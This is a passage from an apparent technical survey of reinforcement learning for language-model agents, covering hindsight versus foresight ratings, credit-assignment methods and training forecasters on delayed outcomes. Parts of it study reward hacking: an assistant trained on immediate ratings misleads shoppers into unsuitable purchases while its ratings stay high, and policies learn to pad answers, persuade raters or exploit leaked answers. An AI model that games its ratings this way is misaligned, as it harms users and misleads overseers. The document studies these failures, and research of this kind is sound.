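| After an outcome simulated by the large model | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means at least 71 percent of the customers bought something unsuitable and would have been better off leaving the shop. Immediate ratings did less damage with DPO, a method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons, where the average was −0.51. Immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered the true benefit when the assistant recommended restaurants or courses.

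They then recruited 200 people and had half shop with each of two assistants, both trained versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants received a requirement, questioned the assistant and decided whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
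| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who chose to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those ratings could not have told which assistant was misleading its customers. The study covered only 10 shopping scenarios and used replies generated in advance, but the differences in benefit and regret were large.

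### How much the simulator matters

Replacing the large simulator with the assistant's own model lowered the benefit only from 0.18 to 0.12. But the shop is easy to simulate, because the product details determine whether a television meets the requirement. How restaurants will react to a short delivery can't be read off a list in this way. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough for longer chains of cause and effect.

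They also argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, because those errors do not depend on what it tells the customer. This rules out persuasion as a way to raise the reward, but a model can still learn to exploit a fixed error. If the simulator leaves out the restaurants' goodwill, for instance, the buyer will learn to order too little.

The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping it after N steps can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most γ^(N+1) times the largest possible difference. With daily steps and a γ of 0.99, the bound is 73 percent of that difference after 30 days, 40 percent after 90 and 2.5 percent after a year.

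Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight ratings because reward hacking returned in their loan experiment when approval was based on simulated decisions. They would keep foresight ratings and find other ways to stop an assistant from flattering its rater. The shop and loan experiments differ in whether the outcome could be trusted. In the shop, the simulated outcome showed whether the product was suitable, which is what the customer cared about. In the loan task, the score rewarded using nationality, so approval based on the consequences had the same fault. Hindsight is therefore safer for the wholesaler if the buyer cannot manipulate the profit figure; otherwise, foresight is safer.

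### Rating before or after the outcome

The owner could rate an order on the day, after the quarter's profit is known, or after a simulated quarter.

| Time of rating | Errors that enter | How late results can check the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | Wrong forecasts; persuasion by the agent | Compare the recorded forecasts with actual profits |
| After the real outcome | Luck; outcome bias; manipulation of the result | Only indirectly, because the result has already influenced the rating |
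| After a simulated outcome | Anything the simulator gets wrong; outcome bias if the rater sees only one simulated result | Compare the simulated profits with actual profits |

Ratings made after the real outcome have the longest delay. They also invite *hindsight bias*, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Averaging many such ratings reduces the effect of luck, but the average may still not measure profit. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students rated a man who chose between a sure $200 and an 80 percent chance of $300, on a scale from −30 to 30. They rated taking the gamble 7.5 when it won and −6.5 when it lost, an average of 4.7 at those odds. They rated taking the sure $200 9.3 when the gamble would have won and 15.1 when it would have lost, an average of about 10.5. A learner trained on these ratings would take the sure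 $200, although the gamble pays $240 on average. The students may have valued caution, but a wholesaler that makes thousands of small purchases would usually want the higher average payoff.

To measure outcome bias, the owner could give several raters the same order with different results attached, as Baron and Hershey did. A simulator can also reduce the bias, because the rater can look at the average of a hundred simulated quarters instead of one quarter that did or didn't have a frost.

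Ratings made before the outcome are easiest to check if the rater records them as forecasts in dollars. If orders that the owner expected to add $500 add only $100 on average, the owner was too optimistic. But detecting a difference of $500 still takes the 288 quarters of each kind calculated earlier, or about 29 with a good price index. Zhang holds language-model judges and simulated rollouts to the same standard as learned critics.

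The buyer also stops trying ideas that the owner rejects, so actual profits provide little information about them. The check can therefore correct an owner who approves too much, but it cannot identify the early payment that the owner wrongly rejected unless the buyer occasionally tries rejected ideas at random.

Correcting the overseer carries a further risk with MONA. If the owner raises approval for whatever preceded high profits, the approval gradually becomes a value function, and the owner will eventually approve a successful hack. The owner can limit this risk by investigating why a forecast failed before changing the approval.

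## Dividing one result among a language model's steps and tool calls

Suppose a language-model agent opens the wrong customer database at turn 3 and then does 57 turns of careful work on it. The task fails at turn 60, and the only reward is 0. The transcript contains every turn, so the learner has much more information than the final score. Zhang counts 56 methods from January 2024 to July 2026 whose main contribution is a way of dividing credit when training language models.

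### Sixty equal shares

Suppose the agent opens the wrong database in half of its runs and fails in exactly those runs. If half of a GRPO group succeeds, every token in a successful run gets an advantage of +0.5 and every token in a failed run gets −0.5. Training then makes the 59 sensible turns in a failed run less likely, along with the bad one.

These accidental pushes average out only over many runs. In a simple version, each turn is a choice between two equally likely options, and only the choice at turn 3 affects the result. Each run then moves the turn-3 choice one unit in the right direction and each of the other 59 choices one unit in a random direction. After n runs, the useful movement is n units and the combined size of the accidental movements is about √(59n) units, so the two are equal after 59 runs.

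Zhang estimates that 100 turns make the signal for each action about 100 times weaker relative to the noise, but elsewhere in the survey rejects any universal multiplier. The example supports the second position, because adding turns creates accidental changes elsewhere without slowing learning about turn 3. In a real language model, all the turns share the same parameters, so those changes can interfere with each other. Zhang cites experiments with the RAGEN training system in which agents trained on whole-run credit fell into an "echo trap" and repeated the same safe actions.

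GRPO's baseline is also wrong for most turns, as Tan, Yang and colleagues point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), because it is the success rate from the start of the task. Suppose the agent has opened the wrong database and has a 5 percent chance of success at turn 10. Checking an account number at that turn raises the chance to 20 percent. This good decision still gets −0.5 in four runs out of five if the baseline is 0.5, but its average advantage would be +0.15 if the baseline were 0.05, the chance of success before the check.

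### Finishing a partial answer several times

VinePPO estimates the value of a partial answer by having the model finish it several times. For a partial answer h and K continuations with rewards R_1 to R_K, the estimate is

```
V(h) = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_K) / K
```

The change in V from one step to the next is an estimate of that step's credit. Suppose the model makes a sign error in a four-step algebra problem, and the learner samples eight continuations from each point:

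| Text so far | Correct continuations | Credit for the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 4 of 8 | |
| Step 1 sets up the equation | 6 of 8 | +0.25 |
| Step 2 drops a minus sign | 1 of 8 | −0.625 |
| Step 3 simplifies the wrong equation | 1 of 8 | 0 |
| Step 4 states a wrong answer | finished, reward 0 | −0.125 |

The credits add up to −0.5, which is the final reward minus the initial success rate. Zhang gives the advantage as the final reward minus V at the start of the step, which would give step 1 an advantage of −0.5 even though it improved the model's chances. Taking the difference between neighbouring estimates separates the step's effect from what happens afterwards.

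Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. When the success rate is near one half, the standard error is about 0.18 for each value and 0.25 for the difference between two values. The effect of the sign error stands out from this noise, but the credit for step 1 could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true effect of 0.1 at twice its standard error would take about 200 continuations from each point. Over many training problems the errors average out, as they do with whole-run credit.

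Sampling eight continuations from the start of every step adds about 44,000 tokens to a 1,000-token answer with ten equal steps. Branching at every token would add about 4 million. The 44,000 tokens would be enough to generate 44 more ordinary answers. Zhang found no systematic study of whether more runs with crude credit or fewer runs with precise credit make better use of a fixed budget. VinePPO did improve on its own PPO baselines on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH.

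Running continuations from every step takes much more computation for agents. Eight continuations from each turn of a 60-turn task add 14,640 turns, equivalent to 244 complete tasks. Each continuation also needs a saved copy of the environment. According to Zhang, resetting an agent's environment can take seconds or minutes.

### Training a model to score the steps

With a *process reward model*, the designer uses continuations to create training data instead of repeating them at every policy update. Math-Shepherd, an early method of this kind, works as follows:

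1. Sample solutions to problems with known answers.
2. From the end of each step, sample several continuations.
3. Label the step correct if a large enough share of them reaches the right answer.
4. Train a model to predict these labels from the text.

The trained model can then score each new step without further continuations. A later method, OmegaPRM, reduces the computation needed for labelling by using binary search to find the first fatal error in a solution. If continuations from the midpoint still succeed, the error must come later, so the search continues in the second half. In a solution of 64 steps, six such tests can locate it, provided that the results of the continuations are clear.

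The labels also depend on the model that writes the continuations. A strong model may notice a dropped minus sign and repair it, so the faulty step gets a good label. A weak model may fail to finish the solution from a good step. The scores become less reliable as the policy learns to write solutions unlike those in the training data.

How the learner combines the scores matters too. The usual approach values a position by the sum of the scores that follow it. PURE, a method from 2025, uses the lowest of those scores instead:

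```
sum:      V(s_t) = average of [ r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T ]
minimum:  V(s_t) = average of [ lowest of r_t, r_(t+1), …, r_T ]
```

Suppose a short, sound solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. A longer solution has nine steps that score 0.9 and one incorrect step that scores 0.1.

| Solution | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Nine safe steps and one false one | 8.2 | 0.1 |

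A policy can raise the sum by adding safe steps that contribute nothing, but it cannot raise the minimum that way. The minimum suits a mathematical proof, where one false step can invalidate the conclusion. In the 60-turn task, a very low score at turn 3 would also lower the values of turns 1 and 2, but not those of turns 4 to 60.

Using the minimum score works less well for business decisions, because later decisions can repair earlier ones. If a buyer orders too little on Monday and makes an emergency purchase on Tuesday, the lowest score for the week is still Monday's, however much Tuesday's purchase saved.

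Process reward models also need steps that someone can judge before the task ends. A grader can check an algebraic simplification as soon as the model writes it, but the usefulness of a search query depends on what the search returns.

### Extra weight for planning

HICRA, a method for mathematical reasoning, doesn't try to measure each step's effect. It gives more weight to *planning tokens*, the parts of an answer where the model decides how to approach the problem, than to routine calculation. A simple rule of this kind is

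```
A′_t = A_t + α·|A_t|   for planning tokens
A′_t = A_t            for all other tokens
```

where A_t is the ordinary whole-answer advantage. With α at 0.2, a planning token gets +0.6 instead of +0.5 in a successful answer and −0.4 instead of −0.5 in a failed one. Training therefore reinforces successful plans more strongly and discourages failed ones less.

HICRA favours planning because of the order in which the models learn. According to Zhang, models in the HICRA experiments first became reliable at routine procedures and then improved at strategy. HICRA performed significantly better than uniform credit in those experiments.

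HICRA gives extra credit based on a token's type rather than its effect, so a poor plan in a successful answer gets it too. It might treat opening the wrong database as a routine action and not single it out.

CARL updates the policy on decisions where it is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its action probabilities. It matched its own full-update baseline with 72 percent fewer gradient updates. This reduces the work of updating the policy, but not necessarily the work of collecting runs. Uncertainty is an imperfect guide to which decisions need updating, since a policy can be confident in a wrong action or undecided between two equally good ones.

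### Critics that work turn by turn

AgentPRM applies temporal-difference learning and generalized advantage estimation to whole turns, so its critic makes one prediction per turn. Once the critic has learned how often runs with the wrong database fail, its prediction falls at turn 3. The method needs no continuations from saved environments, and Zhang reports that it was eight times as sample-efficient as process reward models trained with continuations. But basing predictions on other predictions introduces bias.

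SWEET-RL gives its critic information that the agent will not have when it is in use. This can include the correct answer, the rest of the transcript and hidden parts of the environment. In outline:

```
score(t, a) = critic(what the agent has seen, action a, hidden information)

train the agent to prefer the higher-scoring action,
using only what the agent has seen
```

For the database task, the critic could be told which database is correct, so it would not have to infer this from many failures.

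The hidden information can make the preferences misleading when the agent faces real uncertainty. Suppose switching supplier gains 100 in 60 percent of cases and loses 900 in 40 percent. A critic given the actual case ranks switching higher 60 percent of the time. Training the agent only on which action won each comparison makes it more likely to switch, although switching loses 300 on average. Keeping the size of each difference in the training signal would avoid this.

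The critic also has to be accurate where the agent most needs it. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary PPO critics on two agent benchmarks. In ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks in a simulated home described in text. In WebShop, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that meets a request.

To test the critic, researchers sampled several possible actions from the same point in a run and continued the run several times from each. They then checked how often the critic ranked a pair of actions in the same order as their average results. Its accuracy fell as the remaining task got longer, and was close to guessing in the third of cases furthest from the outcome.

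This matters for turn 3 because a critic can predict returns fairly well overall and still be unable to tell which of two early actions is better. The test is also a way to check a critic before relying on the credit it assigns.

### Predicting success separately

Liu and colleagues' own method, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic that predicts the probability p_t of eventual success. It turns changes in this probability into credit:

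```
d_t   = p_(t+1) − p_t
S_t   = d_t + λ·d_(t+1) + λ²·d_(t+2) + …
A_t   = (ordinary return-based advantage) + β·c·S_t
```

At the end of the run, the actual result replaces the prediction. The constant β sets the size of the success credit, and c, between 0 and 1, measures how reliable the success predictions currently are.

Suppose the predicted probability of success drops from 0.5 to 0.05 when the agent opens the wrong database at turn 3, and stays at 0.05 until the task fails. With λ at 0.9, turn 3 gets about −0.45, turn 2 about −0.41 and turn 1 about −0.36. Turns soon after the mistake get almost nothing, and the last turn gets −0.05. This puts little blame on later turns, but turns 1 and 2 still get much of the blame for the mistake at turn 3.

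The reliability weight c multiplies two measures. One compares the predictions' average squared error with the error from always predicting the overall success rate, and the other measures how much of the variation in success the predictions explain. When the predictions are right on average, the two measures are essentially the same number, although Liu and colleagues call them complementary. If both are 0.4, their product is 0.16, so multiplying them mainly makes SCALE more cautious.

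Both measures average over a whole batch of predictions, so accurate predictions near the end of runs can hide poor ones near the beginning. Their test of PPO critics exposed this weakness.

SCALE did better than the ordinary methods in their experiments. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on BFCL-v4, which tests function calling, and AppWorld, where agents operate simulated applications. The scores are averages over four attempts:

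| Training | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.25 | 26.68 |
| SCALE without the success output | 43.25 | 39.91 |
| SCALE without success credit | 46.25 | 43.97 |
| SCALE without the reliability weight | 48.00 | 45.83 |
| Full SCALE | 51.75 | 49.12 |

According to the formulas, removing the success output should leave ordinary PPO, but the version without it (second row) scored 7 points higher than PPO on BFCL-v4 and 13 points higher on AppWorld. Some of SCALE's advantage over PPO therefore seems to come from a difference that isn't in the formulas. Adding success credit accounts for about 5 points on each benchmark.

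### Comparing actions from matching situations

GiGPO compares what happened after different actions in the same situation, without a critic or extra continuations. It runs one task several times and looks for turns where the agent received identical observations. For a group of matching turns, the step advantage is

```
A_step = (return after this turn − average return after the matching turns)
         / standard deviation of those returns
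```

GiGPO adds this, multiplied by a constant, to the whole-run advantage. Some versions omit the division.

Suppose four runs reach the same page of search results in WebShop. In two runs, the agent clicks a suitable product and buys it, after two more turns in the first run and three in the second. In the remaining two, it clicks an unsuitable product and fails. With a discount factor of 0.95, the returns are about 0.90, 0.86, 0 and 0, averaging 0.44. Without the division, subtracting this average gives the successful clicks +0.46 and +0.42, and the others −0.44. The method also discourages loops in successful runs, because an agent that returns to a page five turns later has a higher discounted return on the second visit than on the first.

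An agent can receive the same observation in different situations. An ALFWorld agent may stand in front of the same closed refrigerator twice, once holding the egg it needs and once empty-handed. If GiGPO groups these turns, their history becomes a confounder because it affects both the agent's next action and whether it succeeds. A later method, HGPO, therefore also matches turns by their recent history.

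All the runs also share the same hidden layout. If the egg is in the second cabinet, opening that cabinet gets more credit than opening the first, even though the agent had no way of knowing where the egg was. This kind of luck averages out only across tasks that put the egg in different places.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), published in September, varies the balance between step credit and whole-run credit from turn to turn. Its method, GACA, measures how surprising each response was under the policy, using the average negative logarithm of its token probabilities. With c_t for this surprise divided by the run's average, the rule is

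```
w_t = the smaller of  0.5 + 0.25·c_t  and  1
A_t = (1 − w_t) · whole-run advantage  +  w_t · step advantage
```

A response of average surprise gets 75 percent of its credit from the matching situations, and a response twice as surprising gets all of its credit from them. The calculation reuses probabilities already computed for training and adds 0.09 seconds to an update that takes about 372 seconds.

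Experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld compared this rule with fixed weights:

| Weight on step credit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (whole-run credit only) | 85.9% |
| 0.5 at every turn | 93.1% |
| 0.75 at every turn | 92.4% |
| 1 (step credit only) | 84.6% |
| GACA | 96.9% |
| GACA's surprise scores shuffled within each run | 88.5% |

Most of the gain over whole-run credit comes simply from mixing the two kinds of credit. The result with shuffled scores suggests that it also matters which turns get the higher weights.

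It is less clear why surprise should be the right guide. The theory behind GACA is that a surprising response often means the policy is choosing between different actions, and that this choice affects the result. The GACA paper tested both claims on a trained ALFWorld agent by restoring 64 situations and sampling new responses.

In the situations with higher surprise scores, two sampled responses led to different actions 17.9 percent of the time, compared with 10.4 percent in the others. But the values of the actions did not clearly vary more in those situations. The estimated variation was 0.171, compared with 0.250 in the low-score situations, and the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.36 to +0.20. This second test could easily have missed an effect, because all eight responses led to the same action in 47 of the 64 situations. Still, the second part of the explanation lacks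 clear support.

### Reassessing each step after success

HCAPO, the method of Tan and colleagues, adapts the hindsight ratio to language models. The original ratio asks how much more likely an action looks once the outcome is known. HCAPO gives the language model the successful outcome and computes the probability it would now assign to each response it already wrote. Averaging the log-probabilities over tokens keeps long responses from getting tiny scores. With q_t for the resulting score, the method uses

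```
ρ_t = q_t / (average q over the run),  kept within fixed limits
Q_t = ρ_t · γ^(T−t) · R
A_t = GRPO advantage + ω · (Q_t − group average of Q) / (group standard deviation of Q)
```

The constant ω weights the hindsight term. In successful runs, Tan and colleagues set negative hindsight terms to zero, so the method can only add credit to a step.

The denominator of ρ_t differs from the original one. It should be the probability of the same action before the outcome was known, but HCAPO uses the average hindsight score of all the actions in the run. The two can disagree about which action mattered. Suppose a successful run consists of one routine action and one decisive one:

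| Action | Probability before the outcome is known | Probability after | Original ratio | HCAPO's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the order page | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Checks which database is current | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 |

Knowing that the run succeeded triples the probability of the check and leaves that of the routine action unchanged, so the original ratio gives more credit to the check. HCAPO gives more credit to the routine action because it is easier to predict. Tan and colleagues justify their denominator by noting that an action's ordinary probability is the average of its probabilities given each possible outcome. That is true for one action in one situation, but it does not justify treating different actions in a run as interchangeable.

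HCAPO also cannot identify the mistake at turn 3 of a failed run. If failure earns 0, Q_t is 0 at every turn, whatever the ratio, so the hindsight term does not depend on what the agent did. The method can only add credit to selected steps in successful runs.

Even with the original denominator, the score would be the model's estimate of which actions are associated with success. HCAPO never tries a different action, so its scores can't show whether a successful run would have succeeded anyway. If a customer happened to call with the missing account number, the model might still credit the agent's elaborate search. In Zhang's evidence tiers, such scores rank below comparisons of real reruns.

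A designer can check a method's scores by using restored-state replay on a sample of turns and comparing each turn's score with the measured difference in success. If higher-scoring turns don't show larger differences, the method may still help training, but its scores don't estimate what each action contributed.

### Letting the agent rate its own progress

A language model can also judge its progress during the task. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Guide, a method in which the agent writes a short assessment before each action. In training, a positive assessment counts as +0.1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −0.1.

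Wang and colleagues add the ratings of individual steps to the run's final reward and use the total in GRPO, which again gives every token in the run the same advantage. The ratings can therefore distinguish one failed run from another, but they don't divide credit among the steps within a run.

The rewards for individual turns can also outweigh the reward for the result. A failed run of 30 turns with only positive ratings would earn 3, while a successful run of 10 such turns would earn 2. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the turn rewards are not potential-based and could therefore change which policy is best. They introduce these rewards only after 40 training steps and remove them between steps 70 and 80.

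Most of the improvement came from having the agent write the assessments before acting, rather than from using them as rewards. With Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, ordinary GRPO reached 83.6 percent. Writing the assessments raised this to 92.2 percent, and also using them as rewards raised it to 95.3 percent.

### Why the scores do not form a ranking

Each of these papers reports a gain over its baseline. The following success rates are all for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

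| Method | Baseline | ALFWorld: baseline → method | WebShop: baseline → method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | GRPO | 77.6% → 90.8% | 66.1% → 75.2% |
| HCAPO | GRPO | 77.6% → 91.4% | 66.1% → 73.8% |
| Self-Guide, with ratings as rewards | GRPO | 83.6% → 95.3% | 65.6% → 80.5% |
| SCALE | PPO | 80.4% → 97.4% | 68.7% → 83.8% |
| GACA | GRPO | 77.6% → 98.2% | 66.1% → 83.6% |

The same method's score varies between papers, so the columns don't establish that GACA is best on ALFWorld or SCALE on WebShop. GRPO by itself scored 6 points higher on ALFWorld in Wang and colleagues' experiments than in the others. GiGPO's score rose from 90.8 to 95.6 percent in a later paper by some of the same researchers, who used newer software and a longer record of recent turns. That 4.8-point rise is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

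Some comparisons reused baseline scores from earlier papers instead of running new experiments. The GACA paper states that its GRPO scores come from the GiGPO paper. The same two scores appear in the HCAPO and SCALE tables, so they may have the same origin. Any improvement due to changes in software or training budget since the GiGPO experiments would be counted as a gain for the new method.

Training length also differs. The original GiGPO experiments used 150 updates, while the smaller GACA model trained for 300 on ALFWorld. GACA reached 92.2 percent after 150 updates, and HGPO reached 94.9 percent after 160 training iterations with a model of the same size. GACA's 96.9 percent came from update 275, which the researchers chose because it scored highest on the same evaluation they report. Its score at the final update was 96.1 percent.

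The margins are also small compared with the uncertainty. At a success rate of 95 percent, a single evaluation on 128 tasks has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. GACA's reported variation comes from evaluating one trained model three times, so it excludes differences between training runs. Zhang found evidence of repeated training in only 10 of the 42 papers audited in full.

A fair ranking of credit methods would require changing only the credit method and keeping the starting model, task version, training budget and grading the same. GACA's comparison of fixed and varying weights comes closer to this than its comparison with published scores, but it covers only one family of methods.

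### Household tasks and long strategic work

ALFWorld and WebShop are short compared with many tasks that agents now do. Zhang gives these typical lengths:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld and WebShop | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| WebArena (using websites) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench (repairing software) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 50–100 or more | 200,000–1,000,000 |

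Trained agents can take even fewer turns. In one sample, the ALFWorld agent trained with GACA took about 10 turns per task, and SCALE's WebShop agent averaged 6.9. By contrast, a wholesale buyer in SMB Bench can make up to 5,400 tool calls before the quarter's profit is known.

A discount factor that works on short tasks may fail on long ones. GACA uses 0.95, which leaves a reward 10 turns away with 60 percent of its weight. In a 60-turn task, the final reward would keep only about 5 percent of its weight at turn 3.

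State matching depends even more on the small size of these environments. In the ALFWorld sample, 96 percent of turns matched at least one other turn of the same task, because the agents kept returning to the same few rooms and containers. On day 40 of a simulated quarter, two buyers would almost never have the same stock, cash and customer orders. GiGPO would then have few comparisons to make unless someone decided which differences to ignore, and ignoring one that mattered would bring back the confounding.

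The benchmarks test some skills that matter in longer work, such as finding information, using it several turns later and recovering from mistakes. But an agent can succeed without weighing this month's profit against next year's, or keeping a customer's trust through a bad season. The simulator also checks success as soon as the task ends, and can repeat the same task as often as training requires.

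Long strategic work also makes it harder to tell a bad choice from missing information. According to Zhang, most current methods do not explicitly make this distinction. An agent that opens an empty cabinet while looking for an egg loses one turn, but a buyer that places a trial order with a new supplier may lose money that quarter, and what it learns may be useful only in the next quarter, after the rollout has ended.

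## Training on real outcomes that arrive days or months later

Forecasting involves the same long wait as strategic work, but it is much easier to score. If a language model gives a 70 percent chance of frost next month, the forecast does not affect the weather, so the result can be used to score any other forecast too. By contrast, a buyer who orders less than the full amount never finds out what a full order would have earned. Some forecasts do affect the outcome; for example, a widely read prediction of a bank run can help cause one.

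This advantage covers only the final probability. If the model ran ten searches before answering, the result does not show which of them helped.

### Scoring a probability

The usual reward is minus the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. With p for the forecast probability and y for the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not),

```
Brier score = (p − y)²
```

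Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. If the true chance of the event is q, the average score is

```
q·(1 − p)² + (1 − q)·p²  =  (p − q)² + q·(1 − q)
```

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is 0 when p equals q. The model therefore earns the highest expected reward by reporting the true chance. With q at 0.7:

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average score |
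|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A reward of 1 for being on the right side of 50 percent would average 0.7 for each of the last three forecasts, so it would not discourage overconfidence.

The honest forecast of 0.7 scores better than a forecast of 0.9 only on average. The 0.9 forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70 percent of the time. A learner needs about 84 questions of this kind before the honest forecast's average advantage of 0.04 reaches twice its standard error. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single result can also lead a model to produce reasoning that merely rationalises the outcome.

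### Past questions with the answers hidden

Researchers can avoid the wait by using questions that already have answers. The model receives only information from before a chosen date, makes its forecast and gets its reward at once.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. Each prompt included news headlines from before the forecast date. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, or −1 if the answer contained no readable probability. They trained on the questions in date order and used each only once, because repeated passes taught the model the answers.

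Standard GRPO made this model overconfident. Suppose the true chance of an event is 90 percent, and in a group of four forecasts two say 0.9 and two say 1. The forecasts of certainty then get these advantages:

| | Event happens (90%) | Event does not happen (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average subtracted | +0.005 | −0.095 | −0.005 |
| Also divided by standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

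Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards, which can give small gains in reward as much weight as large losses and push the model's forecasts toward 0 or 1. With this division, 39.3 percent of the trained model's forecasts fell in the bottom or top tenth of the probability scale, many exactly at 0 or 1, compared with 7.9 percent without it. The most accurate version was trained with ReMax, which in this study subtracts a learned prediction of the reward, and used 100,000 additional machine-written questions.

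Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, point out that yes-or-no questions make noisy rewards, since bad reasoning still has an even chance of success. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 open questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. An 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, gave a short answer and a probability q that the answer was correct. Its reward was

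```
correct answer:  1 + [1 − (1 − q)²]
wrong answer:    −q²
```

Without the extra 1, the reward is a version of the Brier score. An answer with a chance c of being right receives an average reward of c² when the model reports q = c. A guess with a 5 percent chance therefore averages only 0.0025, compared with 0 for answering "Unknown" with no confidence, and a model trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40 percent of the time. Adding the 1 raises the guess's average reward to 0.0525 without changing the best q, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent. When the reward counted only correct answers, the model became so overconfident that its Brier-type score was worse than if it had always reported zero confidence.

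*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the larger Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news. It used the *log score*, which is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. Like the Brier score, the log score rewards honest probabilities, but it penalizes confident errors more heavily. When an event does not happen, the log-score penalty is 6.9 for a forecast of 99.9 percent and 1.2 for a forecast of 70 percent, while the Brier penalties are about 1 and 0.49.

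In these three studies, the researchers' software chose the evidence in advance. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model search for evidence during training, so the reward also affected how it searched. The model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was trained on 2,113 Polymarket questions with a reward of 1 minus the Brier score. Apart from ReMax, the main training methods in all four studies are versions of GRPO, which uses the group's average reward as a baseline.

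### How much the forecasts improved

The two studies by Turtel and colleagues report these Brier scores:

| Test questions | Before training | After training | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202; market price: 0.151 |
| 293 from Metaculus, a forecasting website | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 | Qwen3-235B: 0.226 |

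The 0.190 in the first row comes from combining seven forecasts. The version trained using GRPO without division scored 0.192, and its advantage over o1 was not statistically significant. The market was clearly more accurate than any of the models.

Chandak and colleagues tested their model on 302 open questions from May to August 2025. The model had a better Brier-type score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. The same training raised the accuracy of an older model, Llama-3.1-8B, by 25 percentage points.

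Much of the improvement in these studies was in *calibration*, meaning how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If events given a 70 percent chance happen half the time, the calibration error for those forecasts is 20 percentage points. On the Metaculus questions, the model's average calibration error fell from about 22 to 10 points. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much about the subject. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who knows nothing about the candidates for pope but achieves perfect calibration by assigning each of 100 cardinals a 1 percent chance.

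Afifi and colleagues report that their model beat every commercial model they tested, scoring 0.254 on 265 questions (lower is better) against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That is still slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50 percent, and well behind the market's 0.189. Training did reduce the calibration error from 18.5 to 12.8 points, and the share of questions the model answered rose from 79 percent to almost all. The rise in answers is easy to explain, because failing to answer earned a reward of 0.55 while a forecast of 50 percent earned 0.75.

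The filters that blocked later information may have contributed to the agents' poor scores. On a question about whether Donald Trump would meet Iranian officials, two of Opus 4.5's three searches returned no results, and the filter rejected a Wikipedia page because it contained a date after the cutoff. The trained model made 2.25 searches per question, down from 3.8 before training. Searching less is sensible when searches often fail, but it could hurt performance on the open web.

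### How later information leaks in

A model that can see information from after the forecast date may look like a good forecaster because it already has the answer. Training with that information can reward the model for finding the answer instead of predicting it.

Including a question in a test can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. Anyone asked this in a 2025 test of settled questions could infer that the answer was no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published set had settled early in this way, and at least 10 percent in another were trivial for a similar reason. Turtel and colleagues therefore restricted their 2025 test to questions originally due to close before they assembled it.

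Machine-written questions can also contain their own answers. More than 40 percent of the questions that Chandak and colleagues selected from their first drafts included the answer in the text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for such hints. Training improved the model's forecasts once they removed the leaked answers.

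Search engines are another source of leaks, because websites update pages without changing their dates. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and restricted the results to January to September 2024. They found a page dated January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which it won in October. Search rankings can leak information even when every page is old. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. Chandak and colleagues used monthly news archives instead of live search engines, and excluded articles from the last month before a question's resolution date.

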